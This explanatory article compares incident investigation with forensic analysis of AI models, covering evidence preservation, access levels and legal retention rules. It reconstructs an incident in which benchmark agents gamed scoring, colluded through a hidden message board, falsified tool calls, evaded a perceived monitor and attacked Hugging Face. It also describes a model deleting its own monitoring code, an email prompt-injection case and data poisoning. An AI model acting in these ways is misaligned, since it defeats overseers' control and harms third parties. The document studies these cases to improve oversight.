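# Separating incident investigation from forensic analysis of AI models

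## The two tasks and the evidence each one uses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits set for it, including near misses. Two kinds of inquiry can follow. Incident investigation uses records and interviews to reconstruct what happened, in what order and under what conditions. Model forensics examines the model itself, by running it again or looking inside it, to find out why it acted as it did. No published scheme appears to divide the work exactly this way, though several come close, and researchers have not agreed on terms for it.

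*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives an example of why the second inquiry matters. A company catches its model deleting the code that monitors the model's actions. Investigators can establish from the logs which command the model ran and when. They may not be able to tell from the logs whether the model was deliberately escaping oversight or was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

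The post calls a harmful action misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. It lists ten cases, involving Claude, Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek models, in which alarming behaviour turned out on closer study to have a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to show that this happens, so they are poor evidence of how often alarming behaviour is harmless. They do show that a bad action in the logs is not enough to establish motive.

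### What investigators work with

Most of the systems at issue are built on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave behind, notes that checkpoints can help investigators see how a model changed during training and came to be the way it is. When a model processes an input, it computes intermediate values called activations. These exist only while the model runs, and operators rarely save them. The model artefacts are the weights, checkpoints, activations, training data and training logs.

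Records exist outside the model. A prompt is the text the model receives, and it usually opens with a system prompt, the standing instructions of whoever deploys the model. Many systems also fetch documents from a searchable collection, called a retrieval store, and add them to the prompt. An agent is a model that can act as well as write. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to another program to do things like search a database, change a file or send a payment. Staeves and colleagues point out that traces of a tool call show both that the tool was available and that the system used it.

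Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the action and that users often do not see. It reads like an explanation, but it may not reflect what drives the behaviour. A transcript is the saved sequence of inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs in one run. Configuration files and deployment documents are records too. They matter because even a product like ChatGPT runs its model inside a larger program that checks inputs and processes outputs, and the fault may lie entirely in that program.

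| | Incident investigation | Model forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened, in what order and under what conditions? | Why did the model act as it did, and would it do so elsewhere? |
| Evidence | Logs, prompts, transcripts, tool calls, configuration, deployment documents, interviews | A runnable copy of the model, weights, checkpoints, activations, training data and logs |
| Skills | Digital forensics, security response, interviewing, knowledge of the deployment | Design of experiments on models, statistics, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) |
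| Output | A timeline, with the conditions and failed safeguards that contributed | A finding about the cause, with a stated degree of confidence |

Incident investigation can borrow much of its method from computer security, though responders need some retraining. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published the abstract of a talk on how security teams' standard response plans change when the target is a model or an agent. Responders have to set up new records in advance, such as prompt logs and baselines for detecting drift in a model's behaviour, and learn to recognise unfamiliar kinds of failure.

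Model forensics has fewer established methods to borrow than incident investigation does. Staeves and colleagues paired questions an investigator might ask with the traces that might answer them, and judged that existing forensic techniques could establish what actions an AI system performed. To establish a model's intended purpose and capabilities, or whether it had memorised particular content, an investigator could obtain the evidence by established means but would need new techniques to analyse it. They advise starting with ordinary documents, audit results and version histories, and often treating the model itself as a last resort. This advice is for criminal cases, where findings have to withstand challenge in court. A developer choosing between two repairs can act on much weaker evidence, and may well find it worthwhile to examine the model early.

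### Three levels of access

What either inquiry can establish depends on what the investigator can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish three levels:

- White-box access covers the model's internals and their history, including weights, checkpoints, training configuration and training data. The usual holder is the company that built the model.
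- Grey-box access covers the deployment records, such as logs, prompts, the retrieval store and traces of tool calls, but no weights or training data. A business that runs its service on someone else's model is typically in this position, which is the most common one in practice.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe, such as timing. External regulators and response teams often start here.

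The levels describe what an investigator has access to, regardless of their institutional role. Real cases don't always fit one level neatly, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow one invented incident through all three levels. A regulated financial-advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, a history of its dealings with clients, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers a transaction nobody authorised.

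There are several possible causes. Someone may have planted bad examples in the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. An entry in the retrieval store may be corrupt. An attacker may have hidden instructions in text that the assistant reads, which is called prompt injection. The provider may have changed the model, or the controls on the transaction tool may have been too weak.

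The firm has grey-box access, so it can collect its serving logs, prompts, customer histories, tool-call traces, policy-check logs and the current retrieval store. It freezes the store and exports the traces with timestamps and hashes, digital fingerprints that expose later tampering. Comparing these records, the firm finds that the suspect retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. A check can run as configured and still be too lax, so this does not fully rule out the transaction tool as a cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the firm's finding as medium confidence.

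The model provider can also capture the deployed weights, the fine-tuning data and the training configuration. It uses training-data attribution, a group of methods for estimating which training examples contributed to a behaviour, to link the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. This finding gets a high rating.

The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can preserve the transcripts and version labels it receives, but it later learns that the provider has already updated the model. So it studies a surrogate, an approximate copy that imitates the original's observed behaviour. Using the surrogate, it can show that the harmful steering was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the material the model received. Its conclusion rates as low confidence. When the firm finally files its incident report, it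 draws on both the provider's work and its own, and grades each claim separately.

Because the case is fictional, its ratings are only illustrative, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet tried their workflow across a set of real investigations. The provider's "high" rating looks generous, since they themselves treat attribution and similar methods as indicators that fall short of proof, often approximate in large models and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Staeves and colleagues go further and say that determining how data affected the resulting model requires new techniques. White-box access lets the provider test for poisoned training data, which neither of the others can do directly, but the result may still be ambiguous.

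Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the party first affected by an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it. In this example, the firm sees the harm, but the provider holds the weights and the fine-tuning data.

### Where the border is unclear

Both tasks can be done at different levels of access, so grey-box access doesn't always mean incident investigation, and white-box access doesn't always mean model forensics. A provider reading its own server logs is doing incident investigation. A regulator who sends test questions to a live model is doing shallow model forensics, because they are running the model. The firm in the example would also be doing shallow model forensics if it fed the suspect retrieval entry back to the assistant to see what happens.

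In resampling, an investigator restarts the model from some point in a saved transcript, often after editing part of the evidence in front of it, and checks whether it acts differently. Resampling is a borderline case because it starts from a record, but it belongs to model forensics because it can't be done without a runnable model. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an investigator needs at minimum the saved message history and snapshots of the file system. Even those may not be enough to repeat the run, since the model may have used live outside services that have since changed. As one workaround, the post suggests having a language model simulate the tools' replies.

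Both tasks use the chain of thought. An incident investigator can put it in the timeline as a record of what the model wrote and when. The Alignment Forum post also makes it the starting point of model forensics, because an examiner gets their first ideas about the motive from reading it. Whether the written reasoning actually produced the action still needs to be tested. Staeves and colleagues similarly find that questions about causes can be difficult even when the evidence is easy to get. For the question of which user input led to which action, the useful traces they list are almost all ordinary records such as inputs, outputs and log files. An investigator can obtain all of them by established means, but analyzing them still requires new techniques.

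METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, draws its own line in a different place. METR's *Updates* page lists a post of 28 July 2026, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on the questions that thorough outside investigations should answer. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, the questions fall into two groups. One concerns the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

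- which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards active
- how the agent's reasoning developed over the course of the incident
- whether the agent took active steps to deceive people, and whether separate instances of the model colluded
- whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances

The other group of questions concerns the root cause. Can investigators trace the behaviour to particular runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions? Did the behaviour appear suddenly or unexpectedly? Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably deal with the cause?

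METR's first group of questions draws on both tasks. Records can show which safeguards were active, but someone has to run the model to find out what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The root-cause questions fall mostly within model forensics, although documents and staff memories also preserve the history of a training run. METR's approach therefore combines transcripts and staff interviews with study of the training conditions, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower early ones could get the basic facts out sooner.

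An inquiry may cover only part of such a list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's investigation included the security firm CrowdStrike, alongside reports from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research explains that the agreement for the brief independent investigation limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, which correspond closely to METR's first group. The independent investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training.

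### The term "AI forensics"

Much of the literature uses "AI forensics" to mean using AI to help with forensic work, such as sorting seized files. The other sense, the investigation of AI systems themselves, goes back to *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019), in which Baggili and Behzadan offered what they called its first working definition. They placed the field within digital forensics and defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for handling digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Staeves and colleagues call the first sense "AI for forensics" to keep the two apart. They also find the 2019 definition too narrow, since an AI system can hold evidence of a crime without having failed.

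Baggili and Behzadan wanted their field to answer five questions: what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether malicious actions caused it, who was responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place. These all seem like an incident investigator's questions. Their list of subfields is broader, and separates "AI application forensics", which uses usage and authentication logs, from "AI model forensics", which covers whether a model is authentic, who made it, and whether it contains a hidden backdoor. They also proposed recreating the conditions of a failure in a controlled environment and watching how the model behaves, an early method similar to today's reruns.

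A year later, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) asked in *Towards AI Forensics* whether an AI system caused an incident, and why. They studied systems that someone had deliberately built or altered to do harm, such as a delivery drone retrained to drop its parcel on a person, so "why" largely concerned a human's tampering. More recently, researchers studying language models have asked about the model's own motives. The Alignment Forum post calls this "model forensics", while Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, call much the same task "model incrimination".

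The meanings of the access levels have also changed. Schneider and Breitinger used "white-box" for access to the source code and "grey-box" for access to a compiled model whose memory use the investigator could watch. An investigator with that kind of grey-box access can observe some of the model's internal computation. The financial-advice firm, which has grey-box access in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's sense, cannot.

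## Preserving the evidence for both tasks

Some evidence about an AI incident disappears within a second of the model's answer, and some lasts until a log reaches its deletion date. The model's weights may survive for years, but on the developer's servers, where the harmed party can't access them. Responders have to choose what to copy first, usually before they know whether the fault lies in the model or in the system around it, so they need to protect evidence for both the incident investigation and the forensic analysis of the model from the start.

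### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility. They copy memory first, because its contents vanish when the machine loses power, and leave disks and archives for later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, with nine layers ranked by how quickly the evidence decays.

| Layer | What it holds | What saving it depends on |
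|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory | Activations, and intermediate results that the model reuses as it writes | Instruments installed before the incident; recovery afterwards is mostly an aspiration |
| 2. Assembled context | The full text the model received, including the system prompt and fetched documents | Logging or interception at the moment of the request |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Network messages and tool calls on their way in or out | A capture tool that was already running |
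| 4. Host memory | The working state of the serving program and the agent software | Ordinary memory forensics, which copes poorly with AI software |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and routing decisions | Whether the operator had switched logging on |
| 6. Retrieval store | The documents the system could fetch | A dated copy, made before the next edit |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved actions and the agent's accumulated notes | Whether the agent software records them |
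| 8. Checkpoints and weights | The trained model | Possession; they are stable for whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Usually the original developer's cooperation |

Both tasks need the second layer, the assembled context. An incident investigator uses it to see what the model was given, and an examiner would feed the same text back into the model to run it again.

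Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to collect the most short-lived evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. The most short-lived evidence, such as the context and the tool traffic, is usually gone after an incident unless someone was recording it at the time. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide on a security blog, recommends recording both in the harness, the program that runs the model and passes its requests to tools. The harness handles every assembled context before the model receives it and every tool call before it executes. The recordings should go into storage that the agent can't rewrite. Without them, Darinor warns, a reviewer may have plenty of log lines and still be unable to establish what the model saw, why it picked a tool or whose authority it acted under.

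### Why the harmed party often can't reach what lasts

Weights and training data last partly because they are valuable, so developers store them carefully. Developers also guard them as trade secrets, and the training data may contain personal information. The short-lived evidence often passes through the deployer's own machines, so a deployer that has prepared can capture much of it, but it has to ask the developer for the weights and training data.

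Model providers may well not supply the evidence an investigation needs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard mechanism for providers to disclose evidence. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a vendor's contract may not mention forensic cooperation. A NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

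Even the customer's copy of the transcript may be incomplete. In *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), Earendil complains that providers increasingly return a model's reasoning only as encrypted blocks. It says they also run web searches without showing the customer the source material, and compress long sessions into a form that only they can decrypt. Earendil develops software in this area and wants sessions to be portable, so it is not a neutral source. But if its description is accurate, a deployer could save everything it receives and still lack part of what the model acted on.

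The ranking by decay can also mislead outsiders. Weights come eighth because they are stable for the company that holds them. But a regulator or a customer has no control over that company's release schedule, and the version they need could be gone next week. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators with black-box access to request disclosure early for this reason. In practice, the request should go out on the first day, alongside log collection.

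### The first hours

The most detailed official advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, covering five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The guidance is broader than its title suggests, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

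The fifth practice is to preserve evidence. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a lawyers' summary in National Law Review, the agencies want developers to keep model weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments, and sandbox and network logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. They also want developers to keep the actions and tool calls that safeguards rejected, which can show what an agent tried to do. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. The list covers both tasks, since weights and checkpoints are of little use for building a timeline but are useful for forensic analysis of the model.

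The agencies built the practices around what they call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They count actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so such actions can't be the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction is reasonable for sorting finished cases but less helpful in the first hours, when nobody may yet know whether an attacker was involved. Responders would be wise to preserve the same evidence either way.

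Taken together, the order of volatility and the agencies' practices suggest a sequence for a company that runs an agent:

1. Pause the affected runs and similar agents, and revoke any credentials they used. If the platform can save a run's memory and files in the process, save them, but don't let harm continue for the sake of a better copy.
2. Suspend automatic deletion in every system involved. If another company supplies the model, ask it in writing to hold the exact version and its own logs.
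3. Export the recorded contexts, tool calls and serving logs, including rejected actions.
4. Make dated copies of the retrieval store, the agent's memory, the system prompt, the configuration and the permissions in force.
5. Copy the deployed weights and the relevant checkpoints, if the company holds them, with the software needed to run them.
6. Only then patch, retrain, roll back or rebuild.

Containment conflicts with preservation in the first step, because shutting down a run stops the harm but also clears the memory it was using. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible to keep agents from coordinating with one another, but when the platform discards a container after a run, the container's local files are lost too. Continuously exporting logs to a separate system avoids most of this loss. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and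 collaboration* (2026) reports that most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face break-in investigation were missing a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset.

OpenAI had already carried out several of these steps after an earlier intrusion by its agents. In its technical report, OpenAI says that on 5 July 2026 it took a compromised internal service offline, preserved the service's storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Although it had preserved this evidence, it resumed the evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for detection and response understood that agents were using the service to send each other messages. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the runs that followed.

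### Who signs, and what a signature proves

Responders need to be able to show later that nobody has changed their copy. They usually do this with a hash, a value that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, so an examiner who receives the file months later can compute the hash again and compare it with the recorded one.

A hash alone doesn't show who made the copy, so whoever made it adds a digital signature using a secret key that only they hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A trusted timestamp establishes the date. This works for weights and datasets as it does for any other file, though the files may be enormous. Retrieval stores and agent memories keep changing, so responders have to take a snapshot and sign that. The signature then covers only the contents at the time of the snapshot,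 which may be hours after the incident.

The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and whether it was altered. Investigators conventionally hash evidence when they acquire it, store the copy where nobody can overwrite it, and log every transfer. In the financial-advice example, each party vouches for its own evidence, so the provider signs the weights and the fine-tuning data.

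This arrangement has a weakness when the organisation that signs is also the one under investigation. METR's investigators could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they were relying largely on OpenAI's word for the period before they received the files. If OpenAI had lodged hashes with an outside party on the first day, the investigators could have checked that the files hadn't changed since then.

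Even that would not show what happened to the records before the first hash. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator permissions on the cluster that ran their message board, which probably made it feasible for them to edit or delete messages. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy but could not rule it out. Around 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, in small tests. The hash of a falsified transcript will still match, because a hash only shows whether a record has changed since it was hashed. Investigators need other evidence to decide whether the record was accurate to begin with.

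### Linking the behaviour to an exact model

A regulator who has an authentic transcript of a harmful answer and gets permission to test the model three months later still needs to know that it is the same model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term "model version attestation" for a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the specific model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They describe it as a capability that the field needs and doesn't yet have.

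A version label in the provider's records may not identify exactly which model and settings produced a response, because the same label could cover two sets of weights or a change in the safety filters. For stronger evidence, the provider might hash the weights and settings, then sign a short statement linking each response to those hashes. The customer would store the statement with the transcript. In a later investigation, the provider would have to produce a model and settings that matched the hashes.

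Deployers can already preserve their part of the evidence. Darinor recommends saving a hash of the agent's configuration with each context snapshot, which would show whether the system prompt or tool permissions had changed between two runs. Deployers can't hash the model's weights, however, if they have never had a copy of them.

Attestation would not make a rerun reproduce the original answer. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and the result can also depend on the inference settings, the state of the tools and how the provider routes requests between models. An examiner would know they were testing the right system but would still need to run it many times. A dishonest provider could also sign a false statement, but it would be a specific claim that a court or regulator could test.

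### Updates, rollbacks and deletion

Most threats to evidence are routine. A company that discovers harmful behaviour will often restore an earlier version of the model, which is a sensible way to stop the harm. But if it overwrites the faulty version, examiners lose the model they need to study. A rollback can also damage the timeline if it resets the system prompt, permissions or retrieval store and nobody has saved the old ones.

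In a silent update, the provider changes the model behind a service but leaves the service itself unchanged. The deployer's logs stay intact, so an incident investigator can still work out what happened. The update mainly harms model forensics, because anyone who sends test questions to the service is now testing a different model, perhaps without knowing it. If the new version behaves well, they could wrongly blame the prompt or the retrieved documents for the original fault.

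Short retention periods hurt both tasks. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps data from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, for 30 days by default. It keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement. When the last copy of a transcript is deleted, the incident investigator loses the sequence of events, and the examiner loses the point from which to restart the model. Even perfectly preserved weights are much less useful without a record of the model's input when it went wrong.

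Incidents can go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, describes three recent delays. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach there after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. If logs were kept for only 30 days, the record of the Philadelphia message would have been gone about six weeks before Anthropic noticed the problem. These cases became public because they were serious, so they may not be typical, but records are most needed in serious cases.

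The TechRadar article also points out that an affected organisation has its own evidence, because its system logs record what the agent did there independently of the agent's account. The article advises keeping these logs for longer and out of the agent's reach. They can show that a transcript is false or incomplete, though not why the agent acted as it did.

### Keeping a model usable

A company that preserves only a model's weights can leave nobody able to run it. An examiner also needs suitable hardware, the serving software, the original settings and often a set of tools. The examiner must have permission to run the model and, if the company has encrypted the weights, someone must release the key.

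This distinction mattered after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident. The investigators did have around 1,300 transcripts with the model's raw chains of thought, which is a lot of evidence for a timeline. They also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the remaining 5% or so of agents.

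The investigators couldn't resample the main model to see whether it would still join the attack if the evidence in front of it changed. One of their agreed questions was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. Many of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. Rerunning the same model on solvable tasks would have tested this fairly directly, but the investigators had to argue from transcripts instead. Other questions that needed a runnable model, such as whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, were outside the agreed scope, so access to the model would not have been enough to settle them.

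OpenAI had good reason to be cautious. The model had just escaped its test environment and helped break into another company, and encryption makes a dangerous model harder to steal or misuse. According to its statement, OpenAI restricted access to the model rather than deleting it, so a later examination may still be possible. A compromise would be to let a few named examiners run the model on machines with no outside connection. Since the original test environment was also meant to be isolated, the new one would have to be much more secure.

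The October practices give developers their own reason to keep a usable copy of the model. According to the National Law Review summary, a developer should verify before restarting that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. A saved transcript may be enough for that, but the developer has to run the model to learn whether it would find another way around the controls. Under the practices, developers should also rebuild from verified baselines, including known-good copies of the weights and the harness. Those baselines help with recovery, but examiners need the version that misbehaved, so a developer should store the two separately.

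### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit record-keeping rules, though they apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. A six-month retention period would have covered all three delays in the TechRadar article, although the Act would not normally apply to a research model being tested internally.

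These articles mostly protect the evidence for incident investigation. They preserve logs and documents, but neither Article 18 nor Article 19 requires a provider to keep a runnable copy of a version it has withdrawn. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the Act points towards version attestation but does not define it as a mechanism.

Article 73 comes closer to protecting the model. After reporting a serious incident, a provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article doesn't require the provider to wait for approval. Because the wording refers to investigations, it is less clear that it covers a rollback or an update made purely as a repair. A careful provider would save the original version in either case.

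The Act takes effect in stages, and its original text applied the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so providers can't assume that the August 2026 date applies to their system.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety frameworks, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) argues that these laws don't set out what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the developer must keep. On this reading, a developer could report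 an incident on time, replace the model the same afternoon and still comply with all three laws.

Other rules fill part of the gap that LaRoche identifies. Under ordinary US litigation rules, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a developer could promise in its published framework to keep more. But near misses rarely lead to lawsuits, and a developer that writes its own promise can make it a weak one. Companies also have a motive to keep less, because evidence that helps prevent the next incident could also be used against them. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes the same problem with candid accounts of incidents, which are valuable to anyone trying to prevent the next one but could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when.

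The October practices cover much of what the state laws omit, but they are voluntary. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in court. It also advises companies to reconcile the practices with their deletion schedules and privacy obligations in advance, since an order to keep every transcript may conflict with a promise to delete users' data.

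NIST may issue more detailed guidance. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the agency's report on the May workshop on 2 November, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. MeriTalk reports that this could include updating NIST's log-management guidance to cover model life-cycle events, data provenance and forensic evidence.

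## Reconstructing an incident from logs, prompts and deployment records

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

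The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be solved by the intended route. Agents stuck on impossible tasks explored Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and found they could leave each other messages there. Within hours they had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify those flags. They spent much of the next few days trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

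Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research assembled this account, which no single log contained. They did this in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their methods and mistakes along with their findings, so readers can follow the work step by step.

### Setting the time window

An investigation needs start and end dates before anyone can request records, and the choice affects which causes it can find. OpenAI set METR's investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because an agent first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts support the end date, since they show agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems that day. Checking the start date was outside METR's remit, and nearly all the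 transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later.

OpenAI traces the start of the behaviour to May, when agents in training runs faced tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On 12 May one of them left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing protein database. Others began finding and adding notes the next day. By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders following up a security alert linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

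A timeline that starts in May includes behaviour like that seen in the July hacking tests, but on ordinary office and science tasks, and at least two occasions when staff saw part of the problem. A timeline that starts on 7 July leaves these out, which makes it look as though agents invented the message board under the pressure of impossible hacking tasks. The longer timeline also includes a possible cause in training. OpenAI reports that it trained the internal research model, which drove most of the attack, while the unintended message board and internet access were available, so the model may have learned to use them before the July tests began. Investigators would benefit from moving the start date back until the behaviour no longer appears in the records.

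### Deciding which records to request

Investigators have to request records before they know the cause, so they need a list of possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides one. It draws by analogy on accident investigation, including an aviation scheme that traces a crash from the airline's decisions down to the unsafe act in the cockpit. The paper lists three types of cause and matches each to the records that could confirm it or rule it out.

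| Type of cause | Examples | Most relevant records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how developers trained and built the agent | Poisoned training data, feedback that rewards flattery, a vague system prompt, a faulty harness | System prompts, harness logs, system documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors: the task and surroundings | Unclear instructions, too little time, a tool with excessive permissions, prompt injection | User prompts, fetched documents, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
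| Cognitive errors: how the agent handled the task | Overlooking a warning, misreading a request, pursuing the wrong goal, botching an action | Chains of thought, responses, actions |

Chains of thought, actions and timestamps help with all three types. Ezell and colleagues also want separate logs for each system component, so that an investigator can tell, for example, whether a filter changed the text before the model received it.

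Under one proposal, every incident report would identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include redacted logs. Developers would keep more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it, including complete logs, a history of changes to the training and the harness, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a case study. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal a user's confidential data. Public information was enough to identify a contextual factor, the hostile email, and a system factor, the harness's failure to filter it. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would also need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to determine whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had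 recognised them and complied anyway.

METR's investigators had that kind of evidence for the Hugging Face incident, in two main collections. The first was a copy of the message board. OpenAI exported about 20 million files and directories from the part of Artifactory that held it. About 1.2 million entries had the prefix "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. After grouping the fragments, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Allowing for entries they couldn't classify, they put the total at over 70,000, so counting every entry as a message would overstate the agents' communication about seventeenfold.

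The other collection was the set of transcripts, which eventually numbered about 1,300. The investigators started with far fewer.

### Why 285 transcripts were not enough

During the first visit OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, roughly 285 in all. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents exploited. This is a reasonable way to find some of the attackers quickly, but it favours transcripts that match what the searcher already knows about the attack. It could miss an agent that coordinated the others or built shared tools a day or two earlier.

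On the second visit, the investigators tested the set of 285 transcripts against a random sample of 100 messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, but only three of the 15 agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them.

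The first result, 3 out of 15 messages, was imprecise because the sample was so small. The estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 45%. For 25% of 300, the interval is 20% to 30%. OpenAI's search also missed some matches, so the true figure was probably a little higher. Either way, the investigators had been working without most of the relevant activity.

The investigators asked OpenAI for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI replied that assembling everything would take substantial extra time, and both sides agreed to go ahead without it as long as the report stated the gap. After seeing how large the gap was, OpenAI collected a wider set and invited the investigators back.

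Under a much simpler rule, the new set included every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by the "zz" prefix. It contained 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The new and earlier sets partly overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. Because the rule didn't depend on what an agent had done on the board, the new set also included several hundred agents that never joined the attack.

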